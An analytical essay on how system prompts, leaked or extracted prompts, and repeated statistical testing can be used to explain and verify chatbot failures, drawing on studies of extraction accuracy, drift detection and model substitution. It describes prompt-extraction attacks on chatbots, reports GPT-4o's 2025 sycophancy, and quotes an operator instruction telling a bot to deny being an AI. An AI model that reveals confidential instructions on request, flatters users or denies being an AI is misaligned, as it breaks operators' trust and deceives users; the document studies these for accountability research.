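Publishing the exact wording of a safety rule probably helps some people get around it. Anthropic nevertheless publishes long passages on weapons, malicious code and child safety, which suggests it considers the added risk acceptable. A company that disagrees could withhold the few most sensitive lines and mark where they belong. It could also publish each version only after replacing it. A delay of a few weeks would matter little to readers of a failure report, because they want to know what the chatbot received in the past.

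Frequent experiments make prompts harder to publish. An operator may give different prompts to several groups of users at the same time to find out which works best. Many of these prompts last only a few days, and people who know which version they have may behave differently, which would spoil the comparison. But these tests also create confusion that a public record could clear up, because two people in different groups can honestly report different answers. The operator could attach a version number to every reply and publish the wording once the experiment is over. Readers would then at least know whether two screenshots came from the same prompt.

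After sorting the topics of official and community-collected prompts, Neumann and colleagues surveyed 109 users about what they want from system prompts. They overwhelmingly wanted transparency. They especially wanted prompts to reflect the values of privacy protection and freedom from bias. They also wanted some control over the instructions, but how much depended on which part of the chatbot's behaviour the instructions affected.

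The survey's sample is small and favouring more transparency takes no effort, so the results can't show how many people would read a prompt that runs to thousands of words. A short, accurate summary might satisfy a user who wants to know whether a chatbot has instructions to take political sides, but a tester needs the exact text to rerun a test, because a summary could omit the sentence that caused the failure.

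## Leaked and extracted prompts as evidence

OpenAI, Google and most of their competitors don't publish the system prompts for their main chat apps, so a reader who wants to check a ChatGPT or Gemini failure against the prompt has to look for a leaked one, meaning a text that outsiders have made public. Usually somebody has persuaded the chatbot to write out its instructions. People have also taken prompts from software that runs on the user's computer, such as the programming tool Claude Code, by reading the program's files or recording the prompts as the program sends them to the model. Text taken from software is more reliable because no model had to reproduce it.

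Volunteers gather leaked prompts in public collections on GitHub. In *Configuration, Not Conscience*, Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026) merged four of these collections in June and July 2026, for a total of 407 prompts from 62 vendors. Anthropic had itself published 31 of these, and outsiders had extracted or reconstructed the other 376. *AISPA* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that people who run such collections say they repeat an extraction in separate chats and check that the text stays the same and fits the product.

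### Why a leak may be genuine

A language model can copy text from its input very accurately, and the system prompt is part of its input. We would expect the wording of an invented prompt to change from one chat to the next, so when several people get the same words in separate chats, they are probably seeing copies of one real text. For Claude and Grok, outsiders can also compare some leaks with an official version.

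In July 2025, several different approaches to extracting the system prompt for ChatGPT's new study mode produced the same text, so Willison thought it was the real prompt. Willison's post about it is collected in *55 posts tagged “system-prompts”*.

The evidence for GPT-5's hidden API prompt was more varied. Tommy Hughes extracted a text that set a value called "oververbosity" to 3 on a scale from 1 to 10. Willison couldn't confirm it, but found the same unusual phrase in older leaks from ChatGPT. When asked for its current oververbosity setting, GPT-5 answered "about 3/10", although the question mentioned neither the number nor the scale. That could be a lucky guess, but it is better evidence than another identical copy of the extracted text would have been.

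### Agreement about the wrong thing

Several people can get the same text from a model even if it isn't in the system prompt. In late 2025 Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to write out a long document about Claude's values. Gizmodo reported that Reddit users then obtained passages with identical wording. Willison (2025) waited to write about the document until Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed that it was real. The model had memorised much of it because Anthropic had used it in training.

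Askell also said that the extractions "aren't always completely accurate". Anthropic published the full document in January 2026. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, reports that it runs to over 35,000 tokens, more than ten times the length of the published Opus 4.5 prompt. A tester who pasted the extracted text into an API request as a system prompt would have tested Claude under conditions that its ordinary users never had.

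Models can also be consistently wrong. In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to extract prompts from 41 commercial models and counted an extraction as successful if repeated attempts agreed closely enough. All 41 models met this standard, but 11 named the wrong developer, most often OpenAI, and six of those never named the right one. The researchers suspect that these models learned the error from other companies' chatbot output in their training data.

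Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that without an official text to compare against, their score measures agreement rather than accuracy. They also reached the models through OpenRouter's API, where a company's app prompt normally doesn't apply. Some of the models may therefore have had no hidden prompt and may have described how they had learned to behave.

Two collections may also agree because one maintainer copied a file from the other, or because both copied the same social media post. Ten identical files from one extraction are no stronger evidence than one. Most leaks lack even a matching copy, since Patsakis and colleagues found no match in another collection for 341 of their 407 files.

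### How accurate extractions are

The cleanest way to measure the accuracy of prompt extraction is to test it on prompts that researchers already know. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023) did this with 11 models in *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*. For GPT-4, they recovered at least 90% of the text for 86% of the prompts, but recovered every sentence exactly for only 63%. When agreement between attempts gave them high confidence in an extracted text, they had recovered nearly all of the prompt more than 90% of the time for most models.

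Those prompts were much shorter than the ones in today's chat apps. 90% is also a loose standard for explaining a failure, because an extraction of a 3,000-word prompt could miss 300 words and still meet it. The instruction about Musk and Trump that users found in Grok's prompt in February 2025 was about ten words long.

More recent results are less encouraging. Of the 41 models Zheng and colleagues tested, only Grok gave something close to the literal text. For 68% of the models, they recovered little beyond a basic identity and general guidelines. They also compared some extractions with known prompts, using a score on which 1 means two texts match in meaning. The text extracted from Grok 4.1 Fast scored 0.89 against the prompt xAI had published. Extractions from Google's Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex CLI, two programming tools with public code, scored 0.87 and 0.67. Because the score compares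 overall meaning, an extraction can score well and still lack the sentence a reader is looking for.

Even an official text may not settle whether a leak is accurate. A later revision of Zhang and colleagues' paper compares the Claude 3 Sonnet prompt they extracted on 13 March 2024 with a version that Askell had posted. Repeated attempts gave the same text, which lacked three of the official sentences and had an extra one about links and videos that Claude can't open. The missing sentences covered views that Claude disagrees with, stereotypes, and controversial topics.

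The official version was dated 4 March, so the researchers think Anthropic may have edited the prompt in the nine days between the two versions. If so, the leaked text was accurate and the official text was out of date. Otherwise, the model left out the same three sentences every time. Someone investigating a complaint about Claude's political answers that week would need to know which explanation is correct, because those sentences are the most likely to matter.

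### Leaks next to Anthropic's official prompts

In a larger comparison, Patsakis and colleagues matched five leaked Claude prompts with the official versions in Anthropic's archive and counted how many five-word sequences from each official prompt also appeared in the leaked one.

| Model | Published prompt (words) | Leaked prompt (words) | Published sequences found in the leak |
|---|---|---|---|
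| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2,819 | 14,190 | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2,882 | 23,425 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3,678 | 21,177 | 76% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,344 | 24,784 | 94% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2,677 | 17,501 | 88% |

Four of the five leaks contain most of the official text. The Sonnet 4.6 leak contains less, possibly because it came from a different date or the extraction was poor. The leaks are five to eight times as long as the published prompts. By a rough automatic count, 57% of their words concern tools and procedures, compared with 17% in the published versions. This fits the fact that Anthropic's archive omits the tool descriptions.

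The match is good evidence that leaks are accurate where they overlap with what Anthropic has published, but a tester could have got that text from Anthropic anyway. It is much weaker evidence for the remaining 17,000 or so words in an average leak, which no official text confirms. Anyone assembling a leak could also have copied the official part from Anthropic's website.

Comparing two leaks to find edits is even riskier. Between the leaked prompts for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, Patsakis and colleagues counted 16,946 added words and 9,959 removed ones. The published prompts for these models are far too short to account for that. Anthropic may have rewritten a lot of unpublished material, or one leaker may have captured more of it than the other. Across a series of leaked Claude prompts, the average change from one prompt to the next was more than ten times as large as in the official series.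 The researchers treat this as a sign of how unstable the leaks are, not as a record of Anthropic's edits.

A leaked prompt can also be labeled with the wrong model. Patsakis and colleagues found that prompts from the same day for an Opus and a Sonnet model can be almost identical, with a similarity of 0.97 out of 1. If a collection mixed up two such files, a reader would be unlikely to notice.

### The "vibe" instruction in GPT-4o

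The GPT-4o flattery problem of April 2025 shows that an accurate leak can still mislead. Willison compared ChatGPT's prompts from before and after OpenAI's hurried edit, which removed the line about matching the user's "vibe". A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator had extracted both prompts from the chatbot.

Willison introduced the old text as the prompt that had caused the sycophancy, and Fortune (2025) reported that Pliny's comparison had identified changes that could have caused it. On 30 April, Willison (2025), in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, noted that OpenAI had not confirmed whether removing the "vibe" line was part of the fix, but chose to believe it was in the absence of a denial. That was a reasonable guess about the edit, but it did not explain why the flattery had started.

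OpenAI later ruled out the line as the cause and blamed training instead. It had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Joanne Jang, OpenAI's head of model behaviour, said that system prompts are too blunt to reliably control subtle behaviour such as disagreeing gracefully, according to VentureBeat (2025).

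As far as anyone knows, the leaked texts were genuine. OpenAI had edited the prompt, and comparing the texts showed what it had changed. The mistake was assuming that a line removed during a repair must have caused the fault.

An older leaked prompt could have helped check whether the "vibe" line predated the April update, as other observers said. If it did, ChatGPT had already used the line without causing the same uproar, so the line was not enough to cause the problem by itself, although it could still have made the new model's flattery worse.

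### The hidden prompt of Grok 4 Heavy

On 12 July 2025, xAI appeared to be hiding the system prompt of Grok 4 Heavy, a version of Grok 4 that spent longer on each answer and came with a $300-a-month plan. Willison published an anonymous subscriber's report, passed on by the AI researcher Jeremy Howard, that Heavy had worked for 98 seconds on a request for its system prompt and then replied that it was unable to show it. The user asked whether this was because the prompt contained explicit instructions not to reveal it, and Heavy answered "Yes."

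The report attracted attention because ordinary Grok 4 revealed its prompt, and Igor Babuschkin of xAI had written that the company deliberately left its prompts unprotected. But the "Yes" is poor evidence, because the question had already supplied the explanation. Grok 4 Heavy also sometimes began to write out a prompt and then stopped. Howard, posting as jph00 in irthomasthomas's thread *Grok 4 Heavy Protects it's System prompt*, suspected that a separate filter was checking the model's inputs and outputs.

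Willison soon added two other explanations. Grok's prompt contains markup tags, and the web page may have failed to display text that included them, so Heavy may have answered the request without the user seeing it. Another user's screenshot supported this by showing text that began like a Grok prompt. But Heavy could also have found regular Grok 4's prompt by searching the web, where xAI had published it. Three days later, xAI said that Grok 4 searched the web when asked for its surname, which makes this more plausible.

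These explanations imply different sources for the text in the screenshot. If the problem was only the display, the text was probably Heavy's own prompt. If Heavy had searched for it, the text was an authentic prompt for another model. Comparing the text with regular Grok 4's published prompt would help only if the two differed, since xAI may have given both models the same prompt. Willison concluded that nobody could tell for sure, because xAI reveals so little about how Heavy produces its answers.

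### The AISPA audit

The uncertainties add up when researchers draw conclusions from many leaks at once. In AISPA, a July 2026 audit, Lin and colleagues examined the prompts of 88 commercial AI products, taken from six GitHub collections. They looked for instructions that protect users, such as a rule against making things up, and instructions that work against users, such as "NEVER say you are an AI language model or an assistant."

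Claude Opus 4.6 proposed passages and labels under eight headings, including privacy, honesty and fairness. Six trained annotators checked the proposals, and three experts made the final decisions, labelling a passage as problematic only if all three agreed. The abstract gives a total of 3,249 instructions, but the final dataset has 2,420 labels on 1,818 passages. Only 74 of the labels are for problematic instructions.

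- All but one of the 88 products had at least one protective instruction, but only 21 had them under all eight headings.
- 34 products, or 39%, had at least one problematic instruction.
- The average number of protective instructions rose from 15.0 per product in 2024 to 38.4 in late 2025, while average prompt length rose from about 9,000 to over 30,000 characters.

To test whether the texts were genuine, Lin and colleagues looked for each prompt's product in the other five collections. They found a match for 50 of the 88 prompts. The best match overlapped by more than 70% for 22 prompts and was nearly identical for eight. The other 38 prompts appeared in only one collection.

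The researchers take high overlap as confirmation that nobody fabricated the prompts. That would be convincing if they had shown that the collections obtained the texts separately, but they report only that different people maintain them. Low overlap is hard to interpret too, because the measure depends on length. It doubles the number of matching characters and divides by the combined length of both texts. The audit's copy of the Claude Opus 4.6 prompt has about 102,000 characters, and another collection's has 237,000 because it includes full tool descriptions. Even if the longer file contained every word of the shorter one, their overlap would be only

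2 × 102 / (102 + 237) ≈ 0.60,

or 60%.

The same difference in scope makes the trend over time less certain. Developers may well be writing longer and more protective prompts, but leakers may also have become better at capturing whole prompts, and fuller copies usually contain more instructions of every kind. The finding that many products contain problematic instructions is less affected, because missing sections can only cause such products to be undercounted.

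Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they can't verify whether the prompts are the exact versions in use. They describe their results as a snapshot of practice at the time of the leaks, and warn that the collections may over-represent products whose prompts are easy to extract. Patsakis and colleagues drew on three of the same six collections, so their results are not a fully independent check.

### From a leak to a particular answer

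If several people separately extract the same text in the same week, and it fits what the product does, we can be fairly confident that the text existed around that date. It is most likely to have been in the system prompt if it mentions things the model couldn't have learned in training, such as a feature launched that month. The extraction date matters a lot. The audit's GPT-5 prompt shares only 26% of its text with the closest match in another collection, which the researchers attribute to different extraction dates and tools.

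It is much harder to show that the text was in use for the user who reported a failure. That user may have had other features switched on, been in a test group with a different prompt, or asked an hour before the prompt was edited. A reporter can reduce this uncertainty by asking for the instructions in the same conversation, right after the bad answer, and publishing the whole exchange. The extracted text then at least comes from the same account and nearly the same moment. It may still be incomplete, and the model's version of the instructions may be skewed to fit the user's complaint, as may have happened with Grok in May 2025.

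Even a perfect copy from the same conversation would leave the cause open until someone compared repeated runs with and without the suspicious line.

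## Detecting a hidden prompt change from outside

Someone without a published or leaked prompt can still notice an edit by asking a chatbot the same questions repeatedly over weeks or months and checking whether the answers change by more than they normally vary. Vasilyev's 30 days of presidential ratings were a small example.

### The procedure

The outsider first fixes the exact wording of a set of questions. Some should concern the reported failure and others should be unrelated, so that the outsider can distinguish a change on that subject from a change across all subjects.

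The outsider then asks each question many times at regular intervals, using a new chat and the same settings each time. The interval has to be shorter than the failure. Grok's off-topic replies about South Africa in May 2025 lasted only hours, so a daily check at midnight could have missed them.

Next, the outsider measures the answers to compare them. For a failure report, the simplest measure is whether the failure appeared. Other measures are the share of refusals, a score on a political scale, and the length of the reply.

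Finally, a statistical test shows whether two periods differ more than chance would explain. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, recommends first comparing two batches of answers from the same unchanged model. If the test finds a difference, the method is too noisy. An outsider can't be certain that a public chatbot is unchanged, but it probably won't have changed between two batches taken minutes apart. Kaplan also wants testers to state how large a change they could have missed, because "no change found" may only mean that they ran too few tests.

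### How many runs are enough

Suppose a failure appears in 5% of runs before a suspected edit and 15% afterwards. By the usual convention, a tester accepts a 5% risk of announcing a change that didn't happen (the significance level) and wants an 80% chance of detecting one that did (the power). The number of runs needed in each period is roughly

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.85) / (0.15 − 0.05)² ≈ 137.

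The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for a 5% significance level and 80% power. The second bracket measures how much the two rates vary by chance, and the denominator is the square of the difference to be detected. A slightly more exact formula gives 140.

If the tester then sees 7 failures in the first 140 runs and 21 in the second, a gap that large would arise by chance only about 0.5% of the time. The same formula gives very different numbers for other changes:

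| Failure rate in the two periods | Runs needed in each period |
|---|---|
| 1% and 30% | About 25 |
| 5% and 15% | About 140 |
| 5% and 10% | About 435 |
| 1% and 2% | About 2,300 |

One screenshot from each period is weak evidence of a prompt change. Suppose one user got a good answer in March and another got a bad one in April. If nothing changed, the failure was as likely to occur in March as in April. The probability of this pair is 14% if the failure rate rose from 5% to 15%, and 13% if the rate was 15% all along. People also tend to post bad answers more than good ones, which makes the pair even less informative.

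Even 140 runs can be too few when the test is repeated. A tester who runs 30 independent daily tests at the 5% level has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm. Dividing the 5% threshold by 30 keeps that chance below 5%, but each period then needs about 280 runs. Spreading the runs over several days also helps, since the date in the prompt can affect the answers.

Running one question 140 times can only show a change in the answers to that question. Kaplan wrote 30 questions for each of two traits, each phrased six ways, and treated each question, rather than each phrasing, as independent because answers to different phrasings tend to agree. In a preliminary run on seven traits, two shifted clearly while the overall score did not change. A monitor that reports a single average for a chatbot's behaviour could therefore miss an edit that affects one subject.

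### ChatGPT in 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), an early study of this kind, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT at the time. It used the API with its default system prompt. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composites fell from 84% to 51%, because the June version called almost every number composite. The share of opinion questions it answered fell from 98% to 22%.

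The researchers also measured how much the answers varied by chance. GPT-3.5 gave a different opinion on 27% of the survey questions in June than in March. When they ran the same version twice, its answers differed on only 2.8% of the questions (March) or 7.0% (June), so chance could not explain the shift.

The results of Chen and colleagues' programming test depended heavily on the scoring. In March, 52% of GPT-4's solutions ran as submitted and passed the tests, and in June only 10% did. But the June version had begun to put formatting marks around its code. When the researchers removed everything that wasn't code, 70% of the June solutions passed, compared with 52% of the March ones. The model had got better at solving the problems but worse at following the instruction to give only code.

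OpenAI offered the two versions as separate snapshots, so nobody had to work out whether the model had changed. *ChatLog* (2023) asked ChatGPT the same questions every day and every month, to catch changes that a comparison of two fixed versions would miss. Its stated aim was to study how ChatGPT changed rather than why it changed.

### "Don't Change My View"

In *Don't Change My View*, Kröger and Barkett (2025) tested whether an outsider could detect a prompt edit that pushes a chatbot towards an ideology. They adapted Prompt Detective, a method Levin and colleagues designed to find out whether somebody was using a company's prompt without permission.

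For each experiment they had GPT-4o write five open-ended questions, for example about the role of religious leaders in a crisis. They put each question to a model repeatedly under one system prompt and then under another. The comparison has four steps:

1. Software converts each answer into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.
2. It averages the embeddings in each batch and calculates how similar the two averages are.
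3. For each question, it mixes the answers from both batches, deals them out at random into two new batches, and calculates the similarity again. It repeats this many times.
4. The p-value is the share of these random splits in which the averages are at least as far apart as in the real one. A value below 5% counts as a change.

If the two prompts have the same effect, it makes no difference which batch an answer came from, so the real split of answers into batches should look like a random split.

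The first experiment started from neutral prompts such as "You are a helpful assistant" and added a sentence that gave the model one of 20 religious or secular outlooks. The second gave the model a quiet sympathy for one of 20 political controversies and conspiracy theories, such as a faked Moon landing, and usually told it to let this influence its answers without saying so. The questions covered general subjects such as inequality and schools, and never mentioned the theories. Some comparisons used the same prompt twice, as a control.

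For the third experiment, Kröger and Barkett took the Grok 4 prompt from xAI's repository and wrote a version with a conservative Christian slant. They added one instruction and changed four others, so that Grok would, for example, check media sources against "biblical values". They couldn't use the edit behind Grok's 2025 "white genocide" replies because it hadn't been released.

| Experiment | Model | Edits detected | False alarms |
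|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | GPT-4o mini | 73 of 77 | 1 of 23 |
| Religion | GPT-4o | 73 of 77 | 1 of 23 |
| Religion | Claude Sonnet 4 | 76 of 77 | 1 of 23 |
| Conspiracy theories | GPT-4o mini | 62 of 62 | 0 of 38 |
| Conspiracy theories | GPT-4o | 62 of 62 | 1 of 38 |
| Conspiracy theories | Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 of 62 | 1 of 38 |
| Grok 4's published prompt | Grok 4 | 37 of 37 | 0 of 13 |

These results are good evidence that five general questions can reveal an edit on a subject they don't mention. The Grok result is weaker than its perfect score suggests. All 37 detections were of the same heavy-handed edit, so they show that the test reliably finds this edit but leave open whether it would find a subtler one. There were also only 13 controls, and a test with a true false-alarm rate of 5% would produce no false alarms in that many controls about half the time.

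A bigger problem is that every control used two identical prompts. The experiments therefore show that the method can detect an edit to a prompt, but not that it can distinguish an ideological edit from a harmless one. Kröger and Barkett acknowledge that Levin and colleagues' test could detect even typing errors in a prompt. They suggest following up an alarm with a separate measurement of the model's political positions, because the similarity score doesn't show which way the answers moved.

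They also collected the second batch immediately after the first, from the same model. A real monitor running for several weeks would pick up differences caused by new model snapshots and changed search results, and repeated testing would increase the chance of a false alarm.

### Cheaper alarms

Other researchers have looked for tests cheap enough to run every hour. Some APIs return the log probabilities of the most likely next tokens, which contain much more information than the chosen token alone. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x" every hour to 189 endpoints (each is one model offered by one provider) and recorded the log probabilities for the first token of the reply. In more than four months they found 37 suspected changes, including one to Grok 4.

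The method does not show what kind of change occurred. The researchers asked some providers about earlier suspected changes. Lambda and Nebius AI replied that they could not share details, and xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply.

Most APIs don't return log probabilities. To detect changes in these APIs, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, searched for short inputs for which two tokens are almost equally likely to start the reply. Even at temperature 0, rounding makes the reply start sometimes with one token and sometimes with the other. A small change to the model usually breaks the tie, and the reply then starts with the same token every time. The researchers checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days, with at most 15 requests a day to each, and found eight lasting changes.

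These alarms can signal when to start a larger test, but a tie that breaks on a meaningless input does not show whether a particular failure has become more common. They also monitor APIs, so they would miss an edit that affects only an app.

### Mistaking a new prompt for a new model

Some outside tests instead check whether a company that resells access to a model is really serving that model. A prompt edit can mislead the people who use these tests. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens.

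The researchers first looked for hidden prompts on 75 endpoints of open models on OpenRouter. An open model comes with an official chat template, which sets out how software should turn a conversation into text for the model. The researchers used this template to calculate how many tokens their message should take up, then compared the result with the number the provider reported. The two counts differed on 44% of the endpoints.

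The 44% figure includes endpoints that reported too few tokens and endpoints whose count varied between requests, so it doesn't measure how many had a hidden prompt. Only nine endpoints had a surplus that stayed the same across requests. The largest was 25 tokens, enough for a sentence or two, but five of the nine had a surplus of only one token, which is too short for any real instruction.

Even one added token can affect some tests for model changes. Wang and colleagues gave five small open models a system message that was either a single space, the sentence "You are a helpful assistant.", or a customer-service prompt of about 50 tokens. They compared each version with the same model without a system message. The weights stayed fixed, so every report of a different model was a false alarm.

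| Test | Single space | Short sentence | Customer-service prompt | All false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MET | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 10 of 15 |
| RUT | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 8 of 15 |
| LLMmap (adapted) | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 3 of 15 |
| AgentProv | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 15 |

MET, an older test, compares the text of the replies character by character. It raised no false alarms when the researchers compared 36 models with themselves under identical conditions, but a single space changed its result for three of the five models.

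AgentProv identifies a model by the tools it picks rather than the wording of its replies. It offers the model several tools that do the same job, such as three email services, and records which one the model picks. With 20 such tasks and 50 runs of each, it told apart all 630 pairs of different models. The idea is that training fixes these preferences and a short prompt rarely changes them, but longer instructions about tools sometimes do. When Wang and colleagues added a prompt of the kind that programming agents use, AgentProv gave false alarms on two of six models.

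Tests that identify current commercial models can also mistake a changed prompt for a different model. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that identifies a model by asking it 250 times to choose from a short list of options, such as numbers, letters or colours. The test costs less than five US cents for each of the four models priced. When the researchers kept the model the same but made small changes to its settings, such as using a neutral system prompt, the test often rejected GPT-6 Sol, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek Flash as not the advertised model, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 still passed at least 69% of the time. After moderate changes, such as an instruction to answer in lower case, DeepSeek Flash passed at most 1% of the time.

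Miao and colleagues can also identify the likely substitute by finding which other model's usual choices best fit the replies. In simulations with ten replies per question, they identified the right model 99.9% of the time. But the candidates do not include the advertised model with a different prompt. So after an ordinary prompt edit, an auditor who assumed that the provider had replaced the model would wrongly name another model as the substitute.

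### Narrowing down the cause

Asking a chatbot the same questions repeatedly can show that its answers have changed, but usually not whether the prompt, the weights or the search results caused the change. Kaplan describes a study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same API name. By the second test, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. OpenAI can point that name at a new version without telling anyone, so the cause can't be identified from the result alone. An outsider can't fill in the earlier table of old and new prompts and models, because the operator decides which combination to serve.

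A failure that starts suddenly and disappears within hours suggests a prompt edit more than retraining, though an operator could cause the same pattern by sending users to a different snapshot that is already running, or by switching a filter on and off. Hourly monitoring would have shown when Grok's May 2025 failure started and ended.

Turning search off and comparing the app with a fixed model snapshot in the API can help narrow down the cause. If only the app's answers change, the cause is probably the app's prompt, tools or choice of snapshot.

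A dated entry in a public record can be stronger evidence. One of the eight changes that Chauvin and colleagues detected in early 2026 matched an entry in the changelog of the provider Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different model on 29 January. A prompt edit should match the change in behaviour in subject as well as date. If Claude Opus 5 stopped giving children's doses from memory on 30 October 2026, while its answers to unrelated questions stayed the same, the new section on medicines in that day's prompt would be the obvious explanation.

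A prompt edit that matches a shift in behavior only by date is less convincing evidence when edits are frequent. If a company edits its prompt every ten days and a monitor can only place a shift within a two-day window, there is a 20% chance that the window contains an edit by coincidence. Even an edit whose subject matches the shift can mislead, as happened after Grok's July 2025 failure.

The token count is unusual because it measures the model's input. If the reported count for an identical request rises from 20 to 60, the provider has probably added text, unless it has changed how it divides text into tokens or counts them. But chat apps don't normally show this number, and a provider may leave its own text out of the count. The count also wouldn't change if the provider replaced one instruction with another that has the same number of tokens.

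Testing both the wording of replies and the choice of tools can also give a hint. If the wording has changed but the choice of tools hasn't, a new prompt is more likely than a new model. Wang and colleagues found this pattern on four of the five endpoints they examined that had surplus tokens. But they also found it when they compared Qwen2.5-7B with a compressed copy of itself, so the pattern doesn't prove that the weights are the same.

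A model can change without a visible change in its answers. Kaplan trained a small reasoning model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. Even when three-quarters of the advice was harmful, the model's answers looked the same as after training on correct advice only. With reasoning switched off, the same weights gave steadily worse answers as the harmful share grew. If an operator retrained a model this way in January and shortened its reasoning in March, someone monitoring its answers from outside would probably notice nothing until March, and might then wrongly blame a prompt edit.

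## Rerunning a reported failure with a known prompt

Suppose a tester has the text of a chatbot's system prompt and wants to check a failure report. The obvious plan is to send that prompt and the reported question to the model many times through the API, and count the failures. If the report is true, the failure should come back at about its original rate. That prediction depends on six premises:

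1. The prompt text is authentic.
2. It is complete.
3. The service was using it for that user at that time.
4. The same model snapshot is still available.
5. The tester can rebuild the rest of the input, such as earlier messages, memory and search results.
6. The tester makes enough runs.

All six premises have to hold. A tester who was 90% confident of each, for unrelated reasons, should be only 0.9<sup>6</sup>, or about 53%, confident of all of them. If the failure doesn't come back, either the report or one of the premises is false, and the tester can't tell which from the rerun. If the failure does come back, the premises matter less, because the rerun shows that this prompt and model can produce it, though something else might still have caused the original failure.

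A company's archive is fairly strong evidence for the first premise, but outsiders can usually confirm only part of a leaked prompt. The second and third premises are harder to establish because published prompts are often incomplete and a company can run several versions at once.

The case of the imaginary parent who got a children's painkiller dose from Claude Opus 5 in September 2026 is about the best a tester can hope for, because Anthropic published no new prompt between 24 July and 30 October and the parent had web search off. The tester would still need the same model and everything else that went into the conversation.

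### Models that change or disappear

Companies often withdraw a model within a year or two. For a bias audit described in *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) asked four models in September 2025 to act as a venture capital investor and decide whether to fund a startup and how much to invest. Facchini varied the founder's name, pronouns and university but kept the pitch the same. When Facchini tried to repeat the audit twelve months later, only one of the four models was still available in the same way.

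| Model audited in September 2025 | What happened to it | Notice |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Google shut it down on 1 June 2026 | About 3.5 months |
| Mistral Large, November 2024 version | Mistral retired it on 31 May 2026 | 3 months, though Mistral's policy is 6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Together AI removed it from the service Facchini had used on 14 May 2026 | Only the removal date is documented |
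| GPT-4.1, April 2025 version | Still available, but OpenAI will shut it down on 14 January 2027 | 3 months, though OpenAI's policy is 6 |

DeepSeek has released the weights of V3.1, so a tester with enough hardware could still run it. Outsiders cannot test Gemini 2.0 Flash again because Google never released its weights.

Even the model that was still available gave different results when rerun. Facchini sent the same dated version of GPT-4.1 an identical set of 5,400 requests both times, without a system prompt. In 2025 the model gave founders from Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua an average of €16,950 more than founders from lower-ranked universities. A year later the difference was €12,966, and a premium for founders with French names had disappeared. As a group, the nine effects that Facchini measured changed by more than chance would explain (p = 0.005), although no single effect did under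 the strictest test. A third run five weeks later gave almost the same university premium as the second, which makes ordinary variation between runs a less likely explanation.

The weights may not have changed. OpenAI says in its documentation that it adjusts its infrastructure a few times a year and that this can alter a model's output. Facchini could not tell such an adjustment from an unannounced replacement of the model, partly because the 2025 records lacked the model name that the server returned with each answer. Himmelreich found a larger shift in one GPT-4o snapshot within nine days, using a trolley-problem test.

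A newer model may also answer a request that names an older one. Since 8 October 2026, Google has redirected requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. It announced this in a changelog, but nothing in the replies shows it. In Facchini's test, the newer model favoured founders from elite universities by 0.61 standard deviations, compared with 0.41 for the older one.

xAI does the same with Grok 3, the model behind the July 2025 failure. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* notes that nobody can query Grok 3 any more, and its results show how badly Grok 4.3 would serve as a substitute. Scripted users revealed their views on abortion, asked whether it should be legal, and then pressed twice for a direct answer. An AI judge scored the replies from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). When Grok 3 finally took a position with strongly liberal users, its answers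 averaged 9.2. Grok 4.3's answers to liberal users averaged between 3.9 and 4.7.

A tester who checked a February complaint that Grok simply agreed with liberal users about abortion would find no such agreement today. The difference between the models would barely show in an average over all users, which was 5.10 for Grok 3 and 4.72 for Grok 4.3 with refusals counted as 5.

### What the API adds and leaves out

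Even if the right model is still available, a tester who puts an old prompt into an API request doesn't control everything the model receives. In August 2025, OpenAI was adding the date to API requests for GPT-5, and apparently also a setting for how wordy the answers should be. If a tester reran an August failure in December with the old ChatGPT prompt, the input might contain two different dates. A complaint that GPT-5's answers were too short would be even harder to rerun, because OpenAI's hidden setting would apply alongside any length instructions in the old prompt.

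xAI has published the prefixes it adds to API requests, so testers can read them. But anyone who runs an old prompt for the X bot through the API is testing it together with a prefix that the bot may never have received.

Hidden text is less of a problem when a tester compares two prompts. If the tester runs the model with and without a suspicious line, the hidden text is the same in both sets of runs, so it can't by itself explain a difference in failure rates. It can still raise or lower both rates, or change how strongly the line affects the answers.

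Between March and May 2026, Wang and colleagues measured how much the app and the API differed for seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They asked each version the same questions from nine standard tests through both routes, five times each. They started a new chat for every question, with memory and history off. They also switched off tools, except in Gemini, where they could only ask the model not to search the web. Their software sent each question to the app and the API within seconds of each other to avoid differences caused by updates.

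All seven versions scored higher through the API, by 3.4 percentage points on average, but the gap varied enormously from test to test.

| Version | Test | Score through the API | Score in the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Judging personal disputes | 73% | 44% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | Working out what a pronoun refers to | 94% | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Fast | Judging personal disputes | 86% | 67% |
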